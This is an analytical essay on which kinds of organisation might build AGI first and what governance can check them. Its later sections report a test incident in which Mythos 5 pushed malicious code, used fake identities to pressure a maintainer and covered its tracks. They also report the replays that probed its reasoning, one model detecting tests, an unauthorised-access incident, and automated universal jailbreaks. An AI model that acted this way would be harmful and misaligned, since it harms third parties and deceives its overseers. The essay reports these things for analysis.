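Suppose a start-up makes the decisive discovery and needs *s* months to turn it into AGI. A leading lab learns of it after *k* months and then needs *l* months. The start-up wins if

*s* < *k* + *l*

Half of OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 is about $25 billion, so a start-up that spent $5 billion would have a fifth of OpenAI's research compute. If the work took the start-up five times as long as the lab, *s* would be 5*l* and the secret would have to last more than 4*l*. If the lab needed three months, the secret would have to last more than a year. It would not have to last as long if the remaining work depended more on thought than on chips.

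AI developers find it hard to keep a technical secret for as long as a year. OpenAI unveiled its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained it. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, and published its training method.

A start-up that sells nothing gives competitors no model to study, which should help it keep its methods secret. But its researchers can still leave and take what they know to a competitor. SSI's co-founder Daniel Gross went to Meta in 2025, after SSI had reportedly turned down Meta's offer to buy the company. Alphabet, which owns DeepMind, has invested in SSI and supplied most of its early chips. Alphabet will therefore notice if SSI suddenly wants far more computing power, though its investment doesn't entitle DeepMind to SSI's research.

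### Chinese developers

Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are large technology firms that fund their models with revenue from online shopping, advertising and games. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu are much smaller companies that specialise in AI models. Alibaba and Tencent own shares in both Moonshot and Zhipu. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also runs.

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. It also finds that the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, have been four months behind since January, so the gap was probably smaller for much of 2026. It may now be growing again. On 27 November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned of a gap of up to nine months.

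Other estimates suggest near parity. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 per cent in June, down from 9 per cent in May, after Zhipu's GLM-5.2 topped a ranking for coding agents. By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put it at about 3 per cent. These figures are differences in test scores, and they are a poor guide to how many months separate the two countries, because the last 3 per cent on an easy test can take a year. On Artificial Analysis' harder index, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 29 per cent lower in October than Claude Fable 5.2 did a month later.

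The gap is also hard to estimate in months because models come out at irregular intervals. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that matching a Chinese model with the next American model above or below it makes the gap too long or too short, and prefers to fit smooth lines to both countries' scores. Seven months seems a reasonable middle figure.

Metaculus' median date for AGI is about 41 months away. To catch up by then, a developer seven months behind the leaders would have to make 48 months of progress in 41, which means progressing 17 per cent faster than they do throughout. If AGI is only a year away, it would have to be 58 per cent faster. Distillation and published research help a follower move that fast, but only until it has caught up. To get ahead, it needs a discovery of its own or a long delay in American development.

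Limited access to chips makes this harder for Chinese firms. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, although President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 there. Chinese firms also rent Nvidia chips in South-East Asia and buy Huawei's, which are less powerful and scarcer. At the end of 2025, ByteDance planned to spend about $23 billion on capital projects in 2026, roughly 3 per cent of what the four American giants now plan to spend in total. Bloomberg Intelligence's analysts think Chinese firms get more out of each chip, though this sometimes reduces performance.

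Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, argues that China's advantage is having dozens of capable developers, against three leading American ones. More teams have more chances of making a discovery, but they also divide a limited supply of chips. They mostly face the same shortages, so if one fails, the others are more likely to fail too.

### Why they publish, and what the state wants

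American hosts can run Moonshot's published models, so Moonshot gains users who would avoid a Chinese API and needs no chips to serve them. Alibaba has another reason to publish, which is that people who adopt its free Qwen models may rent its cloud. According to 虎嗅网's *离开大厂的第一百天，他们成了独角兽* (2026), developers have built more than 200,000 models on Qwen. DeepSeek also publishes to attract researchers.

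Publishing makes it harder for a Chinese developer to stay ahead, because American labs can study whatever it releases. A developer that expected to reach AGI first would probably stop publishing. Alibaba has already withheld the weights of Qwen3-Max, a 2025 model with more than a trillion parameters.

The Chinese state supports these companies but, as far as is publicly known, does not run their research. It set up a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) in 2025. That March, state-backed investors in three cities put about 1.8 billion yuan into Zhipu. Local governments also cut electricity bills for data centres that use Chinese chips. All this support is small compared with what Google spends. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mainly about getting factories, hospitals and offices to use AI.

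Officials have more influence through their control over what companies may release and buy. A company must register a chatbot with the internet regulator before offering it to the public, and in 2025 regulators told firms to stop buying some Nvidia chips. These controls can slow companies down. The Financial Times reported that DeepSeek, encouraged by officials, tried and failed to train its next model on Huawei chips, then went back to Nvidia chips for training.

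None of this meets the two conditions for a state project, because officials do not appear to decide when training starts or to take the finished models for their own use. They could change that faster than an American president could, because they face no hostile legislature or independent court. The state also backs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which is already working on an alternative to language models. Its director, Song-Chun Zhu, shares LeCun's doubts about them.

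A Chinese developer would most plausibly build AGI first if the American leaders were delayed by more than seven months while it kept working. An American order to halt training could cause such a delay, as could a blockade of Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the chips that Nvidia and Google design. In a blockade, American labs would still have the chips they already own. As of December 2026, no such delay has happened.

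State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* sets a lower bar, which a Chinese model would meet by reaching first place on a major leaderboard and staying there. That could happen well before AGI, and it would be weak evidence about who was ahead, because American labs use models internally that don't appear on any leaderboard.

### Universities, non-profits and shared machines

Universities can still train large models when a government lends them a supercomputer. In September 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters that had learned from 15 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the total was

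6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

This is about a sixteenth of 10²⁶. Each of the European Union's planned AI "gigafactories", with about 100,000 chips, could close that gap in roughly a month if one research team had the whole machine. The team would still lack the leading developers' unpublished methods.

Non-profits have less money. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, started LawZero in 2025 with about $30 million to develop safer kinds of AI. Anthropic spent that much on compute every seven hours in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI began as a non-profit but set up a profit-seeking arm in 2019 because donations could not pay for the computers it needed.

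Volunteers could in principle pool their own machines, but sending data between them is slow. In ordinary training, the chips share their corrections to the model after every step. For a model with 72 billion parameters, one full set of corrections is about 144 gigabytes, which takes more than three hours to upload at 100 megabits a second. Newer methods let each site train alone for many steps and then send only the largest changes, heavily compressed.

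Covenant-72B, the largest run of this kind as of March 2026, used such a method. Its organisers trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens through Bittensor, a cryptocurrency network. That took 4.8 × 10²³ operations, about 1/210 of 10²⁶. Each participant needed eight of Nvidia's best chips, so few were hobbyists with a spare computer. Roughly 20 took part at a time, and together they had the equivalent of about 400 H100s, less than 1/4,000 of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

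Shared training is growing quickly, though. INTELLECT-1, a similar project from November 2024, took about 6 × 10²² operations, so the record rose eightfold in 16 months. At that pace, a shared run would reach 10²⁶ operations in the summer of 2029, before the median date for AGI. Reinforcement learning should be easier to spread across separate machines, because each can generate attempts at a problem without communicating with the others.

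Even then, an open project could hardly keep a discovery secret. If its contributors found the missing idea, Google could read about it the same day and apply it with far more chips. In the terms used above, *k* would be zero. An open project could build AGI first only if the leading developers had stopped, or if the discovery made computing power almost irrelevant.

### Whether more time helps outsiders

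The general case for outsiders is that the leaders' advantages suit today's method, which may not last. The transformer is nine years old. Metaculus forecasters give a 25% chance that AGI arrives after June 2041, which would leave enough time for another change as large as the transformer. A newcomer could become a leader, as Anthropic did.

The leaders could try to buy the discovery, and at the end of September Anthropic held about four times SSI's last known valuation in cash. But founders can refuse to sell, as Sutskever did. Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, left in March and started a company that investors valued at about $2 billion within months, before it had a product. He controls about 88 per cent of it, so nobody can buy it without his consent. Governments can also interfere. In January 2026 China's commerce ministry began reviewing Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company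 with Chinese founders.

Copying is harder to prevent, and AI models have made copying easier. In the tests of AI research described earlier, models were much better at engineering than at original research, so they help a lab much more with reproducing an idea than with coming up with one. A brilliant start-up can therefore still beat Google to a discovery, but Google can now catch up faster.

An outsider with a new method will win only if AGI requires one and the outsider finds it first and stays ahead long enough to finish. If, for illustration, the chances of these three things are 40, 40 and 30 per cent, the outsider's chance of winning is about 5 per cent. Even if language models were certain to stall, that chance would rise only to 12 per cent, so LeCun's argument is not enough to favour his company.

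## Who can slow or stop the builder: owners, boards and investors

The first builder of AGI will probably be Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or another large American company. Suppose its researchers found that a new model was deceiving them, but the chief executive wanted to continue training it. A government could order a halt if officials heard about the problem in time. Otherwise, training would continue unless someone inside the company could overrule or dismiss the chief executive. A non-profit foundation has that power at OpenAI, but Meta's chief executive can replace any director who tries to overrule or dismiss him.

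### Anthropic's trust and its five classes of share

In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect the directors, who appoint the chief executive. Anthropic keeps this arrangement but divides the votes among five classes of shares, according to its October 2026 filing.

| Class | Who holds it | Share of profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total while Class F exists |
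| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |
| F (a single share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | No | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of three directors |
| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes the other four directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Certain limited matters only |

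Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and its stated purpose in its filing is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Its directors must balance profit against that purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. This duty lets them put safety first but hardly forces them to. Delaware's courts accept the directors' balance as long as the directors are informed, have no conflict of interest and do not make a decision that no sensible person would approve.

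Only shareholders can sue over that balance. In an unlisted company, they must own 2 per cent of the shares, a stake worth about $19 billion at Anthropic's May valuation. In a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough, so going public made it far easier to bring such a case, though not necessarily to win one.

The trust has more practical power. It could at first elect one of five directors, and its share of the board grew over time (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). They get advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, but have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, 2026).

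To stop a dangerous project, the trustees would therefore have to find out about it, persuade their four directors to vote for a halt, and replace any who refused. The board could then order the chief executive to stop the project, and dismiss him if he ignored the order. The trustees might not find out in time. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, quotes Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law, who had seen no explicit rule that management must leave the release of a dangerous model to the board. The board does have a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

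The trust can also lose its majority when a seat is empty. One of its directors resigned in May 2026, and the trust had not replaced him by early October, leaving it with three of the board's six directors. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, normally broke ties, so the trust's directors could not have stopped him without winning over another director.

In October the trustees were a global health executive, a national security analyst, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the group looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. That seems fair, since none of the four made a career in AI, though they can take advice from people who did.

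### How the founders could overrule the trust

Anthropic has always planned for the possibility that the trust might fail, and its *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not published the details, so outsiders could not tell whether the trust could do anything that shareholders disliked. Shortly before the share sale, loops read the company's charter, found no such override, and presumed that it was in the trust's own agreement, which was not public.

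Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, considers this "kill switch" a strength. He argues that trustees who know investors can remove them will push the company in a certain direction, but not too far (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). That may well produce a stable company, but it is less reassuring if the trustees' job is to stop something very profitable, because investors would then have the most reason to remove them.

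The share sale has since changed who can overrule the trust. Public investors have less than half of the general votes, and Amazon and Google have almost none, so investors can no longer outvote the founders. But Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The founders, whom the trust is supposed to restrain, could therefore get rid of it with their employees' help. Many employees joined Anthropic because they worry about AI, and they might refuse. But they might also trust the founders more than four trustees they have never met.

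No founder can do this alone, because the seven decide by majority how to vote their share. If they cannot agree, its votes follow those of the Class A shareholders. Lichtenberg reports that the share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining. Directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which would slow down anyone trying to take over the board. The lapse and the staggered terms will probably matter less for the first AGI than the founders' present power, because all seven were still at the company in late 2026 and forecasters expect AGI around 2030.

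### OpenAI's foundation

The OpenAI Foundation owns 26 per cent of OpenAI's business, but it can appoint and remove all of the company's directors. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it signed a memorandum with California's attorney general that strengthened the foundation's Safety and Security Committee. The committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Anthropic's trustees have no direct power to halt a release.

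At OpenAI, an internal advisory group assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards. Sam Altman, or someone he designates, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. That decision stands unless the board's safety committee intervenes.

OpenAI's arrangement looks stronger than Anthropic's on paper, since the foundation controls the whole board and a state official can cite a signed agreement. The main objection is that nearly every foundation director also sits on the company's board, and Fried told Gioino that Altman had selected that board. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar quoted by Stokel-Walker, thinks directors in that position will find it "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

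OpenAI has made two exceptions. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings without a vote. Both know far more about AI than Anthropic's trustees do.

The committee's clearest power also concerns releases. A lab near AGI might use a model for its own research for months before releasing it, and whether the committee could stop that is less clear. Fried also warns that OpenAI could ask the attorneys general to relax the agreement if the structure made it hard to sell shares at a good price.

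### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The board of a leading AI lab has tried to remove its chief executive against his will only once. On 17 November 2023 the directors of OpenAI's non-profit, which controlled the business then as it does now, dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

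OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman but no way to keep the company running without him. Microsoft and the other investors had no votes on the non-profit's board, but they didn't need them because the employees could take their skills elsewhere. Many employees also expected to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, which his dismissal had put at risk.

The dispute was a poor test of whether a board can stop a lab whose staff want to go on. Gioino reports that safety was part of the reason for the dismissal, while an independent review that Stokel-Walker cites attributed it to a breakdown in trust. The directors also explained very little, even to their own staff. A board that showed employees evidence of a dangerous model might keep the support of many of them.

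Staff will have less power to resist if models take over more of the research. A board could then dismiss a chief executive without crippling the company, but a chief executive could also ignore researchers who threatened to resign over a dangerous project. Such threats are currently one of the few checks on management that need no legal structure.

Fried and his co-author Idan Reiter see the OpenAI case as an example of what they call "Ben & Jerry's risk". When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who could protect the brand's social mission against the owner's wishes. In 2021 the directors refused to renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and in 2022 Unilever gave the partner permanent rights to sell in Israel, the opposite of what the directors wanted. Fried thinks OpenAI's directors similarly made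 their company less safe, since Altman stayed and the directors and researchers most concerned about safety left.

By Fried and Reiter's count, only Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic have ever given such guardians power over investors in a profit-seeking business. The guardians failed at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, but this is limited evidence about whether they can keep AI development safe, because Ben & Jerry's makes ice cream and the OpenAI dispute may not have been about safety. Anthropic's guardians have yet to face a serious dispute. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, who were both at OpenAI during the crisis, later founded AI companies without guardians of this kind, which is perhaps more telling.

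### Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX

Google DeepMind has no board of its own that can defy its owner. Its head, Demis Hassabis, reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who answers to Alphabet's directors. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold a majority of the votes that elect those directors. Alphabet is an ordinary corporation with no stated public purpose to weigh against profit, although its directors have wide discretion to be cautious.

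DeepMind's founders tried to get more independence from Google. When Google bought the laboratory in 2014, it promised them an ethics board, but it never disclosed the members. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind had spent years asking for a separate legal structure, similar to a non-profit's, and that Google had turned it down. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. Hassabis could resign in protest at a project, but he could not stop it if Pichai wanted it to continue.

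Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes at Meta with less than 15 per cent of its shares, according to *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026). The other shareholders therefore bear most of the cost of his mistakes. For years some of them tried to raise concerns about child safety on Meta's platforms at annual meetings, and the company resisted. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle child-safety concerns, according to a Reuters report reprinted in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026).

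One advantage of founder control is that Zuckerberg could abandon a dangerous project tomorrow even if every other shareholder objected, whereas Pichai would have to worry about keeping his job. But the decision then depends on one person's beliefs, which can change. In March 2023 Elon Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and four months later he announced his own AI company, xAI.

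Musk controls SpaceX, which now owns xAI, through shares with extra votes. xAI started as a public benefit corporation but had given up that status by May 2024, according to CNBC. In January 2026 xAI's Grok model produced sexualised images of real people, including children. No director or shareholder other than Musk had the votes to force a change, but X restricted the feature under government pressure, after Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok and Britain's media regulator opened an investigation.

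### The pauses of autumn 2026

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI said that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also now requires a review before staff can use a research model. This review covers part of the period before release. According to Axios, OpenAI had announced a separate two-week pause of some reinforcement learning in August.

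Anthropic slowed down without an incident prompting it. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, until January. Anthropic wants to use the time to improve security and alignment. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effect in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) and found that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days.

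A six-week delay would then lose about 95 per cent of its effect. This is plausible because Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research. If better algorithms account for most progress, as Jared Kaplan has written, the company will have better methods when the large training run starts and will make up most of the time. Competitors can also carry on. But the estimate measures only postponement, and the six weeks could be worth much more if Anthropic's engineers used them to fix a weakness that would otherwise have let someone steal the model.

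As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic's October filing treated slowing down as a matter for the whole industry, and the company alone committed only to letting in outside evaluators. Anthropic announced the delay ten days after closing its share sale. Being listed evidently did not prevent the company from slowing down on its own. But it may have waited until it had the investors' money, and a single delay is not enough to show whether it did.

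As far as is publicly known, executives chose these pauses without a trustee or foundation director having to insist. The pauses are good evidence that managers at both labs will accept a delay of a few weeks, but they don't show what would happen if a board demanded a year's delay and the chief executive refused.

### How outsiders grade the companies

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, publishes the best-known comparison of AI companies' safety practices, the *AI Safety Index*. Its staff collect evidence on each company from public documents and a questionnaire. The December 2025 edition covered 35 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, governance and plans for controlling far more capable systems. A panel of independent experts graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged the grades.

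Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta and three Chinese developers got a D or slightly lower. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of much more capable systems, the area that matters most for AGI.

These grades depend partly on how much a company publishes. A company that publishes a long safety policy gets more credit from the panel than one that takes the same precautions without publicising them. The edition also came out before the pauses and before SpaceX bought xAI, so it is a poor guide to how the companies behave now.

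Anthropic's valuation rose while its grades from SaferAI, a non-profit that rates developers' risk management, fell. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a critical essay on Anthropic, reports that SaferAI cut its score from 2.2 out of 5 to 1.9 in October 2024 because a new version of the company's safety policy had replaced measurable thresholds with vaguer ones. A year later SaferAI cut the score to 1.7.

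In February 2026, the month it raised $30 billion, Anthropic gave up its promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Kaplan defended the change by saying that stopping alone would help nobody if competitors carried on. The essay attributes the change to money, but Kaplan's explanation also fits the facts, since Anthropic had both more investors and stronger competitors than when it made the promise in 2023.

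### Whether selling models makes a lab less careful

A lab that lives on sales pays more for a delay. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic's revenue grew by nearly half, which is about 19 per cent every six weeks. If all of that growth depended on new models, and a six-week delay pushed it back by six weeks, revenue would be about 16 per cent lower than otherwise. At October's run rate, that is

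0.16 × $81 billion ≈ $13 billion a year

The true cost would be lower, because much of the growth comes from new customers for existing models. Google would also lose something if Gemini fell behind, but almost none of its advertising revenue depends on when the next Gemini is released.

Anthropic's founders can outvote its other shareholders, so shareholders are not the main source of pressure not to pause. According to Ya Libnan, the company warned investors in its draft filing that its decisions might conflict with its financial interests in the short, medium or long term. It has less freedom with suppliers, because it owes them much of their money whether or not it trains anything. But with more than $200 billion in cash after its share sale, it could pay the next year's computing bills even if sales collapsed. OpenAI loses more than $10 billion a quarter and needs new investors, so it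 has much less room for a long pause. The two API-selling labs therefore differ in their ability to pause almost as much as Anthropic and Google do.

Income from other businesses has not reliably made large firms careful. Google kept its chatbot from the public until ChatGPT appeared, then announced Bard within about ten weeks. Meta can afford to wait as well as almost any firm, yet it received one of the worst grades in the December 2025 index. The two labs that sell models did slightly better than Google and much better than Meta, the reverse of what one would expect if dependence on sales made developers reckless. With so few companies, the ranking could just as easily reflect who founded them. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI with their own ideas about safety, and would presumably have kept those ideas whatever their company sold.

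Sales can also encourage caution, because customers avoid a supplier they do not trust. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to lift its limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude. Within days, Claude was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, and the company's revenue more than doubled in the next quarter. Better models probably explain most of that growth, but the refusal did not ruin the business.

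Shareholders can sue a company listed on the stock market if it misleads them about a serious risk, so Anthropic now has to be more careful about what it claims about its safeguards.

Customers and shareholders can react only to what they know about, though. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days because users complained. But a lab's own researchers would probably be the only people using a dangerous AGI at first, so nobody outside the lab would complain about it.

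## What outsiders can check when models are sold, published or kept inside

Outsiders can complain about a model only if they can use it or see what it does. A developer can sell a model through an API, publish its weights, or keep it for its own staff, and a state can also keep a model secret.

| How the builder holds the model | Who can test it | Who can monitor its use | Can anyone withdraw access? | Who learns of failures |
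|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sold through an API | Customers, within set limits; chosen testers get more access | The developer | Yes, within hours | Customers and the developer, and often the public |
| Published as open weights | Anyone with the hardware | Each operator, on its own machines only | No | Whoever finds them |
| Used only inside a company | Staff and invited outsiders | The company | Yes, the company | The company, and a regulator if the law requires a report |
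| Kept secret by a state | Officials and contractors with clearance | The agency that runs it | Yes, the agency or its superiors | The agency, and perhaps a few legislators |

### Selling access as a middle course

Shevlane (2022) made the main safety argument for the API in *Structured Access*. Developers had tended to see two options, publishing a system or keeping it to themselves. Structured access is a third option, in which the developer keeps the system on computers it controls and lets other people use it without giving them a copy. The developer has to limit what users can do with the system and stop them from escaping those limits by altering or copying it. Shevlane argued that both are easier with a cloud service than with software on the user's own machine.

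In 2026 Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, or filters that block dangerous requests. The related Mythos 5 had no such filters and was available by invitation only, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Anthropic could also suspend both models for every customer, as it did in June.

An API also lets the developer see misuse. In September 2025 Anthropic noticed that a group it linked to the Chinese state was using Claude to attack about 30 organisations, and closed the group's accounts. If the attackers had run an open-weight model on their own machines, no developer would have seen their requests.

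Limits on users have become harder to enforce. Customers cannot alter Claude's parameters, but they can copy much of its skill through distillation. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has developed an automated way to produce universal jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. It reported in February 2026 that the method worked against the best-defended systems. Still, a developer that discovers such an attack can change its filters for all its customers at once.

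Customers can test only what the developer sells them. They usually see a model's answers and at most a summary of its reasoning, and classifiers block many of the most informative tests. They also learn nothing from testing about stronger models the company has not released. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers an unreleased system, called only Model 2, that was slightly more capable than Mythos 5.

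The same report rates internal use as more likely than customers' use to lead to catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions. This makes sense because a model inside the company may work on the company's own code, security and next models. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that Mythos Preview's most worrying behaviour appeared only in internal use, after the model had passed a 24-hour review. If Anthropic is right about where the risk lies, public sale gives outsiders the least information about the most dangerous uses.

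### Publishing the weights

Outsiders can test open-weight models most freely. UK AISI and its American counterpart tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found it worse at hacking than the leading closed American models. Anyone with enough hardware could repeat the work without Moonshot's permission. Researchers can also study the parameters directly and keep the same version for years, whereas an API seller can change or retire a model at any time.

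Nobody can take back a published model. If someone finds a month after release that a model gives useful help with biological weapons, the developer can publish a safer version, but anyone who wants to build such weapons can keep using the original.

Developers can try to prevent this by removing dangerous material from the training data. UK AISI tested such filtering on open-weight protein models in October 2026 and found it effective, but the protection might not survive if a user trained the model further.

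Restricting a closed model gives defenders some time, which they would lose if a builder published the first AGI. UK AISI found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A lab that restricts a model with dangerous hacking skills therefore gives defenders roughly half a year to fix their software before anyone can download a similar model.

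### The UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 test

In July 2026, UK AISI found out by accident what Mythos 5 might do with internet access and its safeguards switched off. The institute was comparing two simulated computer networks that models had to break into and search for a protected piece of data. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. It switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full ability and allowed internet access so that they could download tools.

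Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of its 35 runs. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5.

In the worst incident, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also left messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and reused its accounts. The maintainer rejected the code. UK AISI found no real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

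The behaviour began on 25 July. Nobody noticed until 28 July, when the institute's security staff saw data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They stopped all the runs within about an hour. UK AISI told the public on 4 August.

UK AISI accepted part of the blame. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions gave Mythos 5 reason to think it could not solve the task within the rules. The institute also had not told the model to leave real people alone, because it did not think a model with safety training needed that instruction. But Mythos 5 also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

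### What the follow-ups found

Mythos 5 had called the people it attacked "personas", so it might have believed they were part of the simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation. On long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work so far and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let the model continue with simulated tools.

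After about four additions, when asked directly, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But even with 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

A simple misunderstanding therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5 was reasoning towards the conclusion that let it finish the task. For example, it took a file of instructions for Claude in the maintainer's project as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. Six of the seven models the team tested this way often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said the attack would cause real harm.

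These replays were also simulations, and a model may behave differently if it detects this. The team left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it detected the simulations too often.

Anthropic published its own analysis on the same day, 23 October. It called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Newer Claude models attacked less, and Opus 5.5 did not attack at all in the replays. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether this is due to better training or greater awareness of being tested. If it is mostly due to awareness, the good results are weak evidence of how the newer models will behave in real work.

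An ordinary customer could not have done this research. It required seeing the models' full reasoning and using the models with the classifiers off, which Anthropic and OpenAI allow only for testers they trust.

### Whether another kind of builder would have told the public

If a research-only lab such as Safe Superintelligence had run the same test in private, the maintainer would still have seen the malicious code and fake accounts, because they were on a public website, but would probably have blamed human criminals. Only the lab could have connected the attack to its model, and without customers it would have had little commercial reason to do so. The public would probably have learned the truth only if the lab or one of its employees had disclosed it.

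Companies sometimes disclose incidents themselves. Anthropic disclosed three of its own on 30 July, before UK AISI published anything, and OpenAI had disclosed one earlier that month. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) lists recent incidents and cites the companies' own posts for Anthropic and OpenAI. For Meta, it cites a Reuters story about a report in The Information.

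A company also has to notice the problem first. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems in January. Anthropic missed the incident when it searched about 141,000 transcripts, and found it in August while gathering records to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. A lab that never had to prepare its records for an outsider might not have found the incident.

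A classified project would be even less likely to tell the public. It might have fewer incidents of this kind, since it could keep its models on machines with no internet connection. But secrecy does not guarantee safety. The US National Security Agency reportedly used a hacking tool called EternalBlue for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw it exploited. A group called the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April 2017, and a month later the WannaCry attack used it to infect more than 200,000 computers worldwide, disrupting British hospitals.

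Secret work can have outside inspectors. In 1988 the US Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which placed inspectors at nuclear weapons plants and published safety recommendations without revealing how the weapons worked. A secret AGI project could have a similar board, but legislators would have to know about the project to create one.

The public learned about Mythos 5 mainly because Anthropic had let an independent public body test it. A research-only lab could also allow such testing, but a lab that sells models has more reason to, because a good result reassures customers and governments. The selling lab can still stop allowing the tests.

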